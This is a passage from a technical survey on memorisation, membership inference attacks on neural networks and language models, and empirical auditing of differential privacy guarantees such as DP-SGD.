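The theorem assumes that many kinds of case have a frequency near $1/n$, that the network cannot predict a kind it has never seen, and that learning one example helps with others of its kind. These assumptions may not hold for real data. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested them by training thousands of networks on random 70% samples of MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each image, they compared networks that had trained on it with networks that had not.

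About 32% of the ImageNet photographs had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing these from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The memorised photographs were therefore more useful than average, although many were mislabelled or odd. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, which has many similar examples of each digit.

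Feldman and Zhang also looked for single memorised photographs that clearly affected the model's accuracy on a particular test photograph. On ImageNet they found 1,641 such pairs, and the two photographs in a pair usually looked alike. The pairs involved 2.9% of the test photographs, most of which depended on only one training photograph. This is good evidence that memorising one example can help with another, but the benefit was clear for only a small part of the test data. Removing a photograph from training is also a more drastic change than learning from it without memorising it.

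More recent evidence is mixed. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training photograph an extra random label and trained a small add-on to predict that label from the network's internal representation. They then penalised the network whenever the add-on succeeded. On ImageNet, suppressing memorisation this way raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy, while training accuracy stayed the same.

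The ImageNet result is compatible with Feldman's theorem, which compares a network with the best possible algorithm, because a network that is far from the best can improve while memorising less. The two studies also measure different things, since a representation may contain enough detail to identify a photograph even if the network could have predicted its real label anyway. But the result is evidence against assuming that less memorisation always means lower accuracy. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, suggest that memorisation is harmful when it replaces learning the real pattern, but harmless when a model has learned the pattern and memorises only the remaining noise. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation also helps because a model can combine rare features it has memorised separately.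 *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, accepts Feldman's theory but considers it unclear how far it applies to typical datasets.

Memorised records are also difficult to find with little computation. Feldman and Zhang tried retraining only the last layer of a network, but this completely failed to detect them, probably because the earlier layers had already memorised them. Dorseuil and colleagues nevertheless report that a last-layer score based on their regression formula identifies the records most exposed to strong attacks better than the loss or the size of the gradient does. The score may rank records usefully without measuring how much the network memorised, but Feldman and Zhang's result is a reason to check it against full retraining.

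### Language models

Large language models usually train on most of their text only once, so a single document has little influence and the average gap is small. Many reported attacks on them compared older documents with ones written after training, and may have detected the difference in date rather than membership. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, avoided this by drawing members and non-members at random from the same web text. They trained over 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters and attacked them using LiRA with 128 reference models.

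After one pass through the data, the attack ranked a random member above a random non-member between 55% and 70% of the time, depending on the model (an AUC of 0.55 to 0.70). When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Documents seen late in training were more exposed than those seen early. But of the 1,000 documents that LiRA scored highest against one model, only 713 were members.

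Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of single documents on OLMo 2 1B, an open model pretrained on four trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They reran a later training stage of 50 billion tokens, following the developer's recipe and data order. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and added one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, to the training data. The developer's own model, trained without these additions, served as the comparison.

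The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and used only once in training. Training on a document raised the average log-probability of its tokens by 0.0221 more than that of its partner's tokens, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The effect was in the expected direction in 85% of pairs, but it varied so much between documents that few stood out. Even with the developer's model for comparison, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 and found 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found 0.19% of members, hardly more than the 0.1% expected from guessing. Attacks without a comparison model had an AUC of at most 0.57.

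This is closer to a gap spread evenly over all records than to the hospital network with 500 exposed patients. Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, warn that a small difference in average loss can hide a large difference in the tails. In the OLMo experiment, however, the AUC overstated how well the attack identified documents.

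Some kinds of document were much easier to identify than others. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each source, the attack found 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. With a single cut-off for all sources, most of the documents it found were papers. Training had made all scientific papers more probable, including those the model never saw, so a common cut-off was too strict for short posts. This may partly explain why Hayes and colleagues, who did not separate sources, found longer documents more exposed.

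Weak evidence about individual documents can also be combined to test whether a model was trained on a collection. With matched non-members and a close comparison model, 13 pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detection. A publisher with thousands of articles could therefore have a good case even if the author of a single article has none. The publisher would need well-matched articles that were certainly not in the training data, because the shift in papers the model was not trained on (0.042 per token) was larger than the effect of training on a paper (0.023).

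Repeated documents are much more exposed. The last column below is calculated from the average effect and applies to a 50-token passage:

| Copies of a paper in training | Average rise in log-probability per token | Members found at 1% false positives | Passage becomes more probable by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% | 3 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% | 7 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% | 55 |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% | 2,900 |

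The detection rates for repeated papers are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies.

The last column helps explain why identifying a document and extracting its text are different problems. Membership inference relies on a change in probability, whereas extraction requires a high probability. If a passage has a probability of $10^{-30}$, it remains extremely improbable after one exposure triples that figure. Even 32 copies, which raised the log-probability by 0.726 per token, would bring it only to about $10^{-14}$. A model is therefore likely to reproduce a passage only if the passage was already predictable or appeared very often. Language models sometimes reproduce training text, and Banaei and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this happens more with duplicated text.

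Hayes and colleagues tested the connection on the 713 members among LiRA's highest-scoring documents. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated how probable the next 50 were. For the easiest document, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting the passage. The model had only 140 million parameters and was trained on each document once, so larger models trained on repeated text may behave differently. Conversely, a model can reproduce a widely copied passage without revealing which of the documents containing it were in the training data.

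## What privacy audits find below the stated budget

A privacy audit tests a privacy guarantee by running a membership attack and reporting the largest ε that the results rule out. This audited ε is normally below the stated one, and how far below depends heavily on what the auditor is allowed to do.

### From error rates to a lower bound

Differential privacy limits an attack's true positive rate to $e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$. Solving for ε gives the audit formula:

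$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Suppose a researcher trains 1,000 models with a certain patient's record and 1,000 without it. The attack classifies the patient as a member for 50 of the models trained with the record and for one of the models trained without it. The true and false positive rates are therefore 5% and 0.1%, and with $\delta=10^{-5}$ the formula gives $\ln 50\approx3.9$.

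That figure depends on a single false positive, which is too few to estimate the true rate reliably. Auditors therefore usually compute a Clopper–Pearson interval (a standard confidence interval for a proportion) for each rate and use the less favourable ends. Here the 95% intervals allow a true positive rate as low as 3.7% and a false positive rate as high as 0.56%, so the audit supports only $\varepsilon\ge1.9$. With ten times as many models and the same observed rates, the lower bound would be about 3.2.

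Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues reduce this loss by estimating the two error rates jointly. In their example, an attack on 200 models has 65 true positives and 25 false positives, each out of 100. Separate 90% intervals for the two rates put ε between 0.30 and 1.49, and the joint estimate narrows this to between 0.52 and 1.27. The upper end limits only the ε that this attack would show with unlimited trials, so the true ε could be higher.

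The number of models trained limits the ε that an audit can prove, even when the attack is perfect. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, trained 500 networks with planted records and 500 without, using no noise, so that no finite ε held. Their attack was right every time, but the audit could show only that ε was at least 4.54, the highest lower bound that 500 trials of each kind can support at 99% confidence. By the same calculation at 95% confidence, proving $\varepsilon\ge8$ takes about 11,000 models of each kind, and proving $\varepsilon\ge10$ takes more than 80,000, even with a flawless attack.

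### What the auditor may do

Jagielski and colleagues set the pattern for audits that retrain many models:

1. Take a dataset and make a second version by replacing $k$ records with copies of a planted record, called a canary.
2. Train 500 models on each version and use them to choose the attack's cut-off.
3. Train 500 new models on each version and count how often the attack says the canary is there.
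4. Put the two counts through the formula, with confidence intervals, and divide by $k$.

The canary is designed to survive gradient clipping. It lies in the direction in which the training data vary least, and its label is the one to which the model gives the lowest probability. Clipping shortens the canary's gradient but does not change its direction, and few other records push the model the same way. On shopping records with a stated ε of 4, this canary gave an audited ε of 0.46, while an earlier membership attack on ordinary records gave 0.04.

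Retraining a large network hundreds of times often takes too much compute. In 2023 Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed how to audit a single training run, using a test that Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues (2024) explain in *PANORAMIA*. The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses the outcomes, and may skip the difficult ones. If the training satisfies differential privacy with $\delta=0$, the auditor can do no better than if each guess were independently right with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which is 73% at $\varepsilon=1$. An auditor who gets 90 of 100 guesses right can claim $\varepsilon\ge1.6$ with 95% confidence, and one who gets all 100 right can claim a lower bound of about 3.5.

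A hospital that has already trained its model can't go back and randomise which records were included. Kazmi and colleagues instead measure how well an attacker with access to the model can tell known training records from synthetic ones, then subtract how well a second attacker does without access. The result is a difference between two lower bounds, so it estimates leakage but doesn't prove anything about ε. Still, it was higher for overfitted models and for models with larger privacy budgets.

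Some auditors see only the final model, while others see every noisy update and may insert gradients directly, without finding a record that would produce them. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) describes the usual form of the second kind of audit, in which each canary is a gradient along its own coordinate, which the auditor reads after every step.

It is easy to work out how well this can succeed. Suppose every record takes part in every step and the canary's gradient has the maximum length $C$. Each reading contains noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$, plus an extra $C$ if the canary is present. Over $T$ steps the extra amounts add up to $TC$, while the noise grows only to $\sqrt{T}\,\sigma C$. The two possible totals are therefore Gaussian quantities whose means differ by

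$$\mu=\frac{\sqrt T}{\sigma}$$

standard deviations. With 196 steps and $\sigma=10$, μ is 1.4, which corresponds to $\varepsilon=6.56$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$. This is also exactly what a privacy accountant would prove for those settings, so with enough trials such an auditor should find nearly the whole stated budget.

### Stated and audited budgets

*Adversary Instantiation* (2021) was the first study to audit DP-SGD tightly, but its auditors could design the whole dataset and insert gradients. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) removed the need for an artificial dataset. It used ordinary data, two training runs and access to every update, and its audited ε values nearly matched the stated ones. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reached 63% to 84% of the stated ε from a single training run with inserted canaries.

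Auditors who see only the final model usually find an ε well below the stated value. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, report that earlier audits of this kind found an ε of about 2 on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10 when the stated value was 8. They then asked how much the network's starting parameters matter, since the proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting parameters.

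Their canary was a blank image. In one set of audits, all the networks started from the same random parameters, and in the other they started from a network already trained without privacy on similar images. That network had little left to learn from ordinary images, so their average gradient on MNIST fell by about half and the canary's gradient stood out. The table also shows results from Jagielski and colleagues, who audited a small network that distinguished T-shirts from trousers. Their results are the best over three clipping lengths.

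| Network and starting parameters | Stated ε = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, new random start each time | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.53 | – |
| Clothing, same start each time | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 1.90 | – |
| MNIST, random start | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.61 | – | 3.41 |
| MNIST, pretrained start | 0.08 | 0.54 | 1.89 | – | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10, random start | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.20 | – | 0.69 |
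| CIFAR-10, pretrained start | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.43 | – | 4.96 |
| CIFAR-10, last layer only, pretrained start | 0.67 | 1.62 | 3.64 | – | 9.33 |

For CIFAR-10 at a stated ε of 10, changing the starting point raises the audited value from 0.69 to 4.96. Shrinking the training set to 1,000 images raises it further, to 6.95. These higher figures mean that nobody could prove a much smaller ε for DP-SGD in general without assuming something about where training begins. They do not show that the randomly started networks were leaking this much, because a different start is a different training run.

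The last row is an exception. The developers train a large network on public images, freeze it, and use private data only to fit the final layer. The auditor still sees only the finished model, yet measures leakage almost as large as the stated budget. The specially prepared starting point made little difference, since an ordinary one gave 9.19. (The paper's introduction gives lower figures for the same comparison, 8.30 and 7.69.) Fitting only the last layer is a common way to get good accuracy with differential privacy, so a hospital that does this should not assume that hiding the intermediate steps gives it a large safety margin. The canary was still an artificial record, though, and ordinary patients may be much less exposed.

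The measured ε also depends heavily on the choice of canary. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) audited the same kind of CIFAR-10 network, at a stated ε of 10, with several planted images. A photograph with a wrong label gave a measured ε of 0.47, a photograph altered to fool the network gave 1.14, and the canary designed by Jagielski and colleagues gave 2.93.

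In another test, Modi and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits so that a quarter of each class had a minority colour. A canary from the minority gave an audited ε of 1.15, and one from the majority gave 0.04. Audited ε therefore varies among natural records, and an audit of typical ones can miss a group at greater risk.

Audits of a single run find an ε far below the stated one when the canaries are images. Modi and colleagues got 0.20 at a stated ε of 10, using 500 mislabelled photographs. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) used optimised canaries on a larger CIFAR-10 network and got about 0.7 to 1.0 at a stated 10, and close to zero at a stated 1. The results also varied widely between runs. *Let's Ask Gauss* got higher values from one run, so the small number of runs can't be the main reason for the low values. Most of the difference comes from whether the auditor can control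 the gradients and see the updates.

### How much of the audited value is assumed

Many of these audited values are not strict lower bounds. Annamalai and De Cristofaro audited fully trained networks using 100 models of each kind. With that many models, the direct formula can prove an ε of only about 3.3, even for a perfect attack. They report 6.48 for MNIST by assuming that the attacker's error rates follow the curve for two Gaussian distributions, which lets them estimate μ from one pair of error rates and convert it into an ε.

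Modi and colleagues prove that this assumption can fail when training uses random batches or when the auditor sees only the final model. Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained their networks on full batches, which avoids the first problem but not the second.

Another common shortcut is to choose the attack's cut-off on the same models used to measure its success. When auditors try many cut-offs, one will look good by chance. Jagielski and colleagues used separate models for the two steps, but many later auditors did not.

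Modi and colleagues calculated the audited ε with and without each shortcut for MNIST networks with a stated ε of 10. The canary was a blank image and the auditor saw only the final model:

| Calculation | 400 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian curve, cut-off chosen on the same models | 3.71 | 4.01 |
| Gaussian curve, cut-off chosen on separate models | 1.58 | 2.31 |
| Direct formula, cut-off chosen on the same models | 1.07 | 1.44 |
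| Direct formula, cut-off chosen on separate models | 0.18 | 0.89 |

The attack and the networks are the same in every row, but the audited ε for 400 models ranges from 0.18 to 3.71. Only the bottom row is a proper lower bound. It also uses the models least efficiently, since half of them go towards choosing the cut-off, and its value rises about fivefold when the number of models increases from 400 to 1,000. The true ε could well be nearer the top row's value, or above it, but most of the 3.71 comes from an assumption.

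These shortcuts matter most when an audited value exceeds the stated one. Such an excess should mean the software is faulty, and finding such faults is one of the best uses of audits. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* uncovered bugs that earlier audits had missed. *Let's Ask Gauss* tested deliberate mistakes, such as scaling the noise to half the clipping length used in training. An excess can also arise by chance. In one of their five last-layer audits, Annamalai and De Cristofaro got 1.37 at a stated ε of 1, which they attributed to ordinary variation between runs.

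### Language models

The stated budgets for language models can be so large that no practical audit could confirm them. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned the billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on emails from the energy company Enron. They added very little noise ($\sigma=1/256$) so that the model would predict new emails about as well as one trained without differential privacy. After $T=2{,}700$ steps, the formula $\sqrt T/\sigma$ gives a μ of about 13,000. If each email takes part in only five steps, which is more realistic for random batches, μ is about 570, but either value gives practically no privacy guarantee.

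The researchers put 3,000 canaries into the training data once each and kept 3,000 similar ones out. With this sample size, even a perfect attack would give a measured μ of only 7.17, so the audit could never have come near the proved value. The attack was far from perfect, but its results were still worrying. For some canaries, the measured μ was above 1.35, the level at which an attacker can identify 75% of members while wrongly flagging 25% of non-members.

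Only one type of canary revealed this leakage. Mitchell and colleagues made it by asking the model itself to write plausible company emails at a raised sampling temperature, which made the text odd. Real emails, random strings of tokens and canaries from earlier studies all stayed below 1.35. The random strings stayed low, though they might seem the easiest to recognise, because the researchers were training only a small set of added parameters, which did not memorise noise easily.

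At moderate budgets the attacks can fail completely. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned the same size of Gemma 3 with and without differential privacy:

| Training | Chance of scoring a member above a non-member | Canaries extracted after 1 insertion | After 50 insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | 96.5% | 30% | 97% |
| ε = 3 | 48.9% | 0% | 0% |
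| ε = 5 | 48.9% | 0% | 0% |
| ε = 8 | 48.9% | 0% | 0% |

At $\varepsilon=8$ the guarantee would allow an attacker to find almost every member, but the attacker here does no better than guessing, which is reassuring about these particular attacks. However, the three private rows are practically identical, even though a budget of 8 permits far more leakage than a budget of 3. The attack is too weak to detect any difference there may be. An average ranking score can also hide a few exposed records, and it does not convert into an audited $\varepsilon$.

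### Why a low result proves little

If a hospital's auditors report 0.5 against a stated ε of 8, the hospital has learned only that one attack had little success with the canaries and access the auditors used. If they trained 200 models, they could not have proved more than about 3.3 by the direct formula, even if the true value were 8. Another canary may give a higher estimate, as the comparisons above illustrate. Jagielski and colleagues consider it hopeless to anticipate every future attack, and recommend audits as a complement to proofs, much as attempts to break ciphers guide the design of new ones.

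A developer can also deliberately lower the audited ε without changing the stated one. Modi and colleagues did this with a training method that regularly discards the records with the largest gradients in each class, and they prove that the stated ε of DP-SGD still holds. On MNIST, the method discarded about 8% of the training data and lowered test accuracy by less than one percentage point. At a stated ε of 10, the audited ε fell from 3.71 to 0.

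That may be a real gain in privacy, since a network can't memorise a record it has stopped using. The researchers are careful to say that it may also be a blind spot in existing audits. They tried to train a canary image that would slip past the filter, and failed. But when they allowed themselves to insert gradients and to know the filter's settings, they broke it. They planted 1,100 gradients in two groups that pulled in opposite directions and largely cancelled out. The filter removed one group and exposed the other, and the audited ε for the whole group of canaries rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it. (A budget for one record allows far more for 1,100 of them, so this doesn't contradict the stated 10.)

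An outside attacker could hardly insert gradients into a hospital's training run, and the same attack failed with planted images, so the filter may protect patients well in practice. However, it discarded every minority-colour digit when these made up only 0.5% of the digits, a drawback that the audit does not measure.

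## Why stated budgets exceed measured leakage

Audits of trained networks often find an ε far below the stated one. The proof behind the stated budget may be too cautious, in which case people in the training data have more protection than the budget guarantees. It is also possible that the attacks used in the audits are weak, and then the gap could disappear as soon as someone publishes a better attack.

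Part of the gap comes only from converting ε into an attacker's success rate. Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms*, skipped that conversion and bounded membership advantage directly from the noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps. Their proof replaces the real training steps with plain Gaussian readings, one at a time, and shows that no replacement makes the attacker's task harder. If every record takes part in all $T$ steps, the result is

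$$\mathrm{Adv}\le 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt T}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian quantity is below $x$. In the earlier audit example, with 196 steps and $\sigma=10$, ε was 6.56. Converting that ε caps the advantage at 0.997, but the direct formula caps it at 0.52. For a DP-SGD run with random batches and $\varepsilon=4$, Mahloujifar and colleagues lower the cap from about 0.97 to 0.36.

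These figures assume add-or-remove neighbours. With replace-one neighbours, the cap in the 196-step example rises to 0.84. This analysis still assumes an attacker who knows every other record and sees every update, so the other explanations have to account for any remaining gap.

### An attacker who knows every other record

Differential privacy protects a patient even from someone who knows the rest of the dataset, but few real attackers know that much. In the earlier blood pressure example, an attacker who knew all the other values could work out the last patient's from the average, but one who knew only the population learned almost nothing from it.

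Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, define a guarantee for the less informed attacker, which they call practical membership privacy. The attacker knows a pool of $2n$ candidates, and the developer trains on a random half of them. With $\delta=0$, the guarantee requires that for every candidate $z$ and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

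$$e^{-\tilde\varepsilon}\;\le\;\frac{\Pr[A(S)\in E\mid z\in S]}{\Pr[A(S)\in E\mid z\notin S]}\;\le\;e^{\tilde\varepsilon}.$$

Both probabilities are averages over all the ways of choosing the other members. The attacker then guesses any candidate's membership correctly with probability at most $1/(1+e^{-\tilde\varepsilon})$. An algorithm with a given $\varepsilon$ always satisfies this definition with $\tilde\varepsilon=\varepsilon$, and often with a much smaller value. For some populations, Lowy and colleagues found that $\tilde\varepsilon$ was 75 times smaller than $\varepsilon$. A mechanism with $\varepsilon=7.5$ then has $\tilde\varepsilon=0.1$, which lowers the limit on the attacker's accuracy from 99.9% to 52.5%.

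This result comes from a simulation of the exponential mechanism, not from a deep network. The mechanism picks one of a short list of candidate answers $w$, with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon\,\ell(w,S)}{2\Delta}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the most that replacing one record can change any answer's loss. In the simulation the mechanism looked for a central point among six records, and the loss was the average distance to them. The pool held 12 candidates. Larger pools take too long, because the calculation runs through every possible training set.

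Ratios this small appeared when the researchers planted two extreme outliers in the pool and let records have lengths up to 50. A stated ε of 10 then corresponded to an $\tilde\varepsilon$ of 0.123. Lowy and colleagues explain this by the attacker's uncertainty about who else is in the data, but their definitions imply that most of it has another cause. Every possible answer in the simulation has length 1. A distant record is nearly equally far from all of them, so it adds nearly the same amount to every loss, and a common amount has no effect on which answer the mechanism picks. Replacing a record can change the losses relative to one another by at most $4/n$, whereas the standard theorem allows for a change of $\Delta=51/n$. The mechanism therefore satisfies differential privacy with

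$$\varepsilon\le10\times\frac{4}{2\times51}\approx0.39$$

on every dataset. Even an attacker who knows all the other records is right at most 60% of the time. The attacker's ignorance can explain a reduction from 0.39 to 0.123, about a factor of three, and the other factor of 25 comes from a loose theorem.

A second simulation, which adds Gaussian noise to the average of 100 records, is closer to DP-SGD. In this simulation, $\tilde\varepsilon$ stayed below 0.9 even when the budget, computed for that pool alone, was 10. The bound behind this figure averages over pairs of neighbouring datasets and would hold even if the attacker knew the other 99 records, so most of the reduction must come from the records themselves. Their length was typically about 4.5, while the clipping limit was 50.

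There is little evidence that real networks leak less about patients when the attacker doesn't know the other training records. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained their CIFAR-10 networks on the same 49,500 photographs and varied only which of 500 others were included. The attacker's comparison models therefore shared almost all of the target's training data, but this made a negligible difference to the success of the attack, LiRA. Knowing the other records may be of little use against a deep network, or LiRA may be bad at using that knowledge.

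Practical membership privacy also weakens with every further release. If a hospital publishes the average blood pressure of its patients, and a week later publishes the average without one of them, a reader can calculate that patient's value. Lowy and colleagues offer the definition as a way to interpret ε, not as a substitute for differential privacy.

### The worst dataset and the longest gradient

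The stated ε must also hold for every possible dataset, including one where a single record pulls the network in a direction that no other record does. But most patients' records pull in a direction that others share. Suppose 10,000 similar patients push the parameters the same way, and each has a 1% chance of being in a batch. Their combined push averages about 100 times one patient's and typically varies by about 10 times one patient's between batches, so adding or removing one patient is hard to detect even before the algorithm adds noise.

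Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Gradients Look Alike*, turned this idea into a proof for a given record and dataset. At each step, they measure how far the record could shift the distribution of updates, given how much the updates already vary between batches. The usual accounting assumes that every step starts from the most revealing model possible, but their composition theorem uses the expected leakage over the models that training tends to reach, which they estimate by training repeatedly. On standard benchmarks, some records had an ε more than ten times smaller than the stated one. Correctly classified records had stronger guarantees than misclassified ones.

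This is stronger evidence than a failed audit because it is an upper bound. If a record's own ε is small, no attack that compares training with and without that record on that dataset can do well. But the protection depends on the rest of the data, and may vanish if the similar patients withdraw their records or if an attacker can plant data. The hospital would also have to be careful about telling patients their individual values, since each value depends on other people's records.

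A simpler kind of per-record accounting uses only the length of each record's gradient. DP-SGD's proof assumes that every gradient reaches the clipping length $C$. If a patient's gradient in the 196-step example is only a quarter of that length at every step, the patient contributes a quarter as much to the updates. The patient's ε at $\delta=10^{-5}$ then falls from 6.56 to about 1.3, and the direct cap on advantage falls from 0.52 to 0.14.

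Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) did this calculation in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, using the gradients recorded during training. Most records had a smaller ε than the stated one, and records with a high training loss tended to have a larger ε. On CIFAR-10, the average ε of the least accurate class was 44.2% higher than that of the most accurate class. For a network trained to classify gender from face photographs, the average ε of the racial group with the lowest accuracy was 35.1% higher than that of the group with the highest. Patients for whom a model is least accurate may therefore also have the least privacy.

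Thudi and colleagues object that this calculation treats the sequence of models seen in training as fixed, when it is random and depends on the record. A patient's gradients may be small along the path that training took but large along another, and the path itself can help reveal whether the patient's record was used. Yu and colleagues' individual values indicate which records are more exposed, but they are not differential privacy guarantees in the usual sense.

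### Updates that nobody publishes

A hospital normally publishes only the finished network, not the thousands of intermediate versions. DP-SGD's accounting nevertheless treats every version as public. Abadi and colleagues added noise at each training step because they had no useful description of how a network's final parameters depend on its data, and adding enough noise at the end to cover the worst case would have made the model useless.

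Hiding the updates can help when the loss is linear, because the gradients then don't depend on the parameters and an attacker learns only the sum of the updates from the final model. Suppose training takes 10,000 steps with $\sigma=0.5$, and a patient whose gradient has length $C$ is in the batch at about 100 of them. An attacker who sees every update and can subtract everyone else's contribution gets 10,000 readings, and the patient's presence in a batch shifts that step's reading by two standard deviations of the noise.

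- If the hospital publishes every update, the attacker can count the readings that are more than three standard deviations above zero. There should be about 13 without the patient and 29 with the patient. A cut-off at 20 gives an advantage of about 0.9.
- If the hospital publishes only the final model, the attacker sees the total. The patient adds about $100C$ to it, but the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of $50C$, and the best advantage is about 0.68.

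The attacker can no longer pick out the few steps in which the patient took part. If the patient takes part in every step, the total is as informative as the full list, because there are no particular steps to pick out.

Earlier proofs that releasing only the final model leaks less than releasing every update cover linear losses and certain convex losses, but the losses of neural networks are generally neither linear nor convex. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, showed that no such proof can cover every loss function by constructing one for which the final model leaks exactly as much as all the updates together. At each step, the gradient of this loss decodes the evidence about membership stored in the current parameters, adds the evidence from the latest update, and stores the new total in the parameters.

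Nobody would train a diagnostic network with that loss, but *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) tested more ordinary ones. The attacker fixes a sequence of gradients before training and sees only the final model. When the attacker inserted a maximum-length gradient along the same coordinate at every step, the audit reached the full stated budget on real networks, so hiding the updates gave no protection. This agrees with the linear example and with the earlier audits of last-layer training, which used full batches and also came close to the stated ε.

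When the crafted gradient entered only some of the steps, the audited value was below the stated budget. Cebere and colleagues closed part of this gap by also letting the attacker choose the loss function. This attacker again reached the stated budget when batches were large relative to the noise, but a gap remained when they were small. They consider this remaining gap strong evidence that hiding updates helps in that case, though less than in convex problems.

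A hospital that trains with small random batches probably gets some extra protection from this, but these results don't let it state a smaller ε. In *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference Attacks*, Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024) report that they tried and failed to derive tighter bounds for an attacker who sees only the final model.

### Attacks that may be weak

Weak attacks also explain part of the gap. Cebere and colleagues used crafted gradients, which consistently outperformed earlier audits, most of which had added a mislabelled photograph to the training data and measured its loss. Aerni and colleagues found similar weaknesses in tests of defences other than DP-SGD. One such defence, HAMP, replaces a model's probabilities with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. Against HAMP, LiRA identified only 2.1% of members at a false positive rate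 of 0.1%. An attack that ignored the probabilities and checked only whether the model correctly classified 18 altered copies of a photograph identified almost three times as many.

Weak attacks can't fully explain the gap, because for some records Thudi and colleagues give an upper bound on leakage well below the stated ε. Their results and the audits are consistent with many ordinary records being much safer than the budget guarantees, while outliers may be much closer to the budget than existing attacks can show.

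### Guarantees against membership inference alone

If the only worry is membership inference, a developer could prove a limit on that and skip ε altogether. Mahloujifar and colleagues do this for membership advantage. Cherubin and colleagues use an equivalent measure called Bayes security, which is one minus the greatest advantage that any attacker can have. They define advantage so that it also works when members are rare:

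$$\mathrm{Adv}=\frac{\Pr[\text{right with the model}]-\Pr[\text{right without it}]}{1-\Pr[\text{right without it}]}.$$

If 1% of candidates are members of the training set, an insurer who always answers "not a member" is right 99% of the time. If access to the model raises that to 99.2%, it removes a fifth of the insurer's errors, which is an advantage of 0.2. This advantage is provably largest when the attacker must choose between two equally likely secrets, so a bound for that case covers all others.

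The exact calculation is slow because an outside observer doesn't know which of the $T$ steps used the record, so it must cover $2^T$ possibilities, each with its own Gaussian distribution. Cherubin and colleagues replace this mixture with a single Gaussian and bound the error, which shrinks as the noise grows. Their formula matches the best existing bounds and takes orders of magnitude less time to compute.

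They also derive a bound for attribute inference, where the attacker knows most of a patient's record and wants to fill in a missing value. In a census, for example, a person's answers may be secret even though their participation is not. DP-SGD was considerably safer against attribute inference than against membership inference, so a developer concerned only with attribute inference can add less noise. However, the bound depends on the dataset, and it offers no protection if membership later needs to be kept secret.

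A limit on advantage is also much weaker than differential privacy against attacks that make few false accusations. For example, a guarantee of $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\delta=0$ implies that advantage is at most 0.1. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this guarantee lets an attacker identify at most 0.12% of members, while the cap on advantage alone would allow 10.1%.

Membership inference privacy, which Izzo, Yoon and colleagues (2022) propose in *Provable Membership Inference Privacy*, has the same weakness in a more obvious form. The developer trains on a random half of a dataset, and the guarantee is that no attacker can tell with accuracy above $\frac12+\eta$ whether a given record was in that half. Differential privacy implies this with $\eta=1/(1+e^{-\varepsilon})-\frac12$, but a developer can sometimes achieve it with much less noise, and so get a more accurate model.

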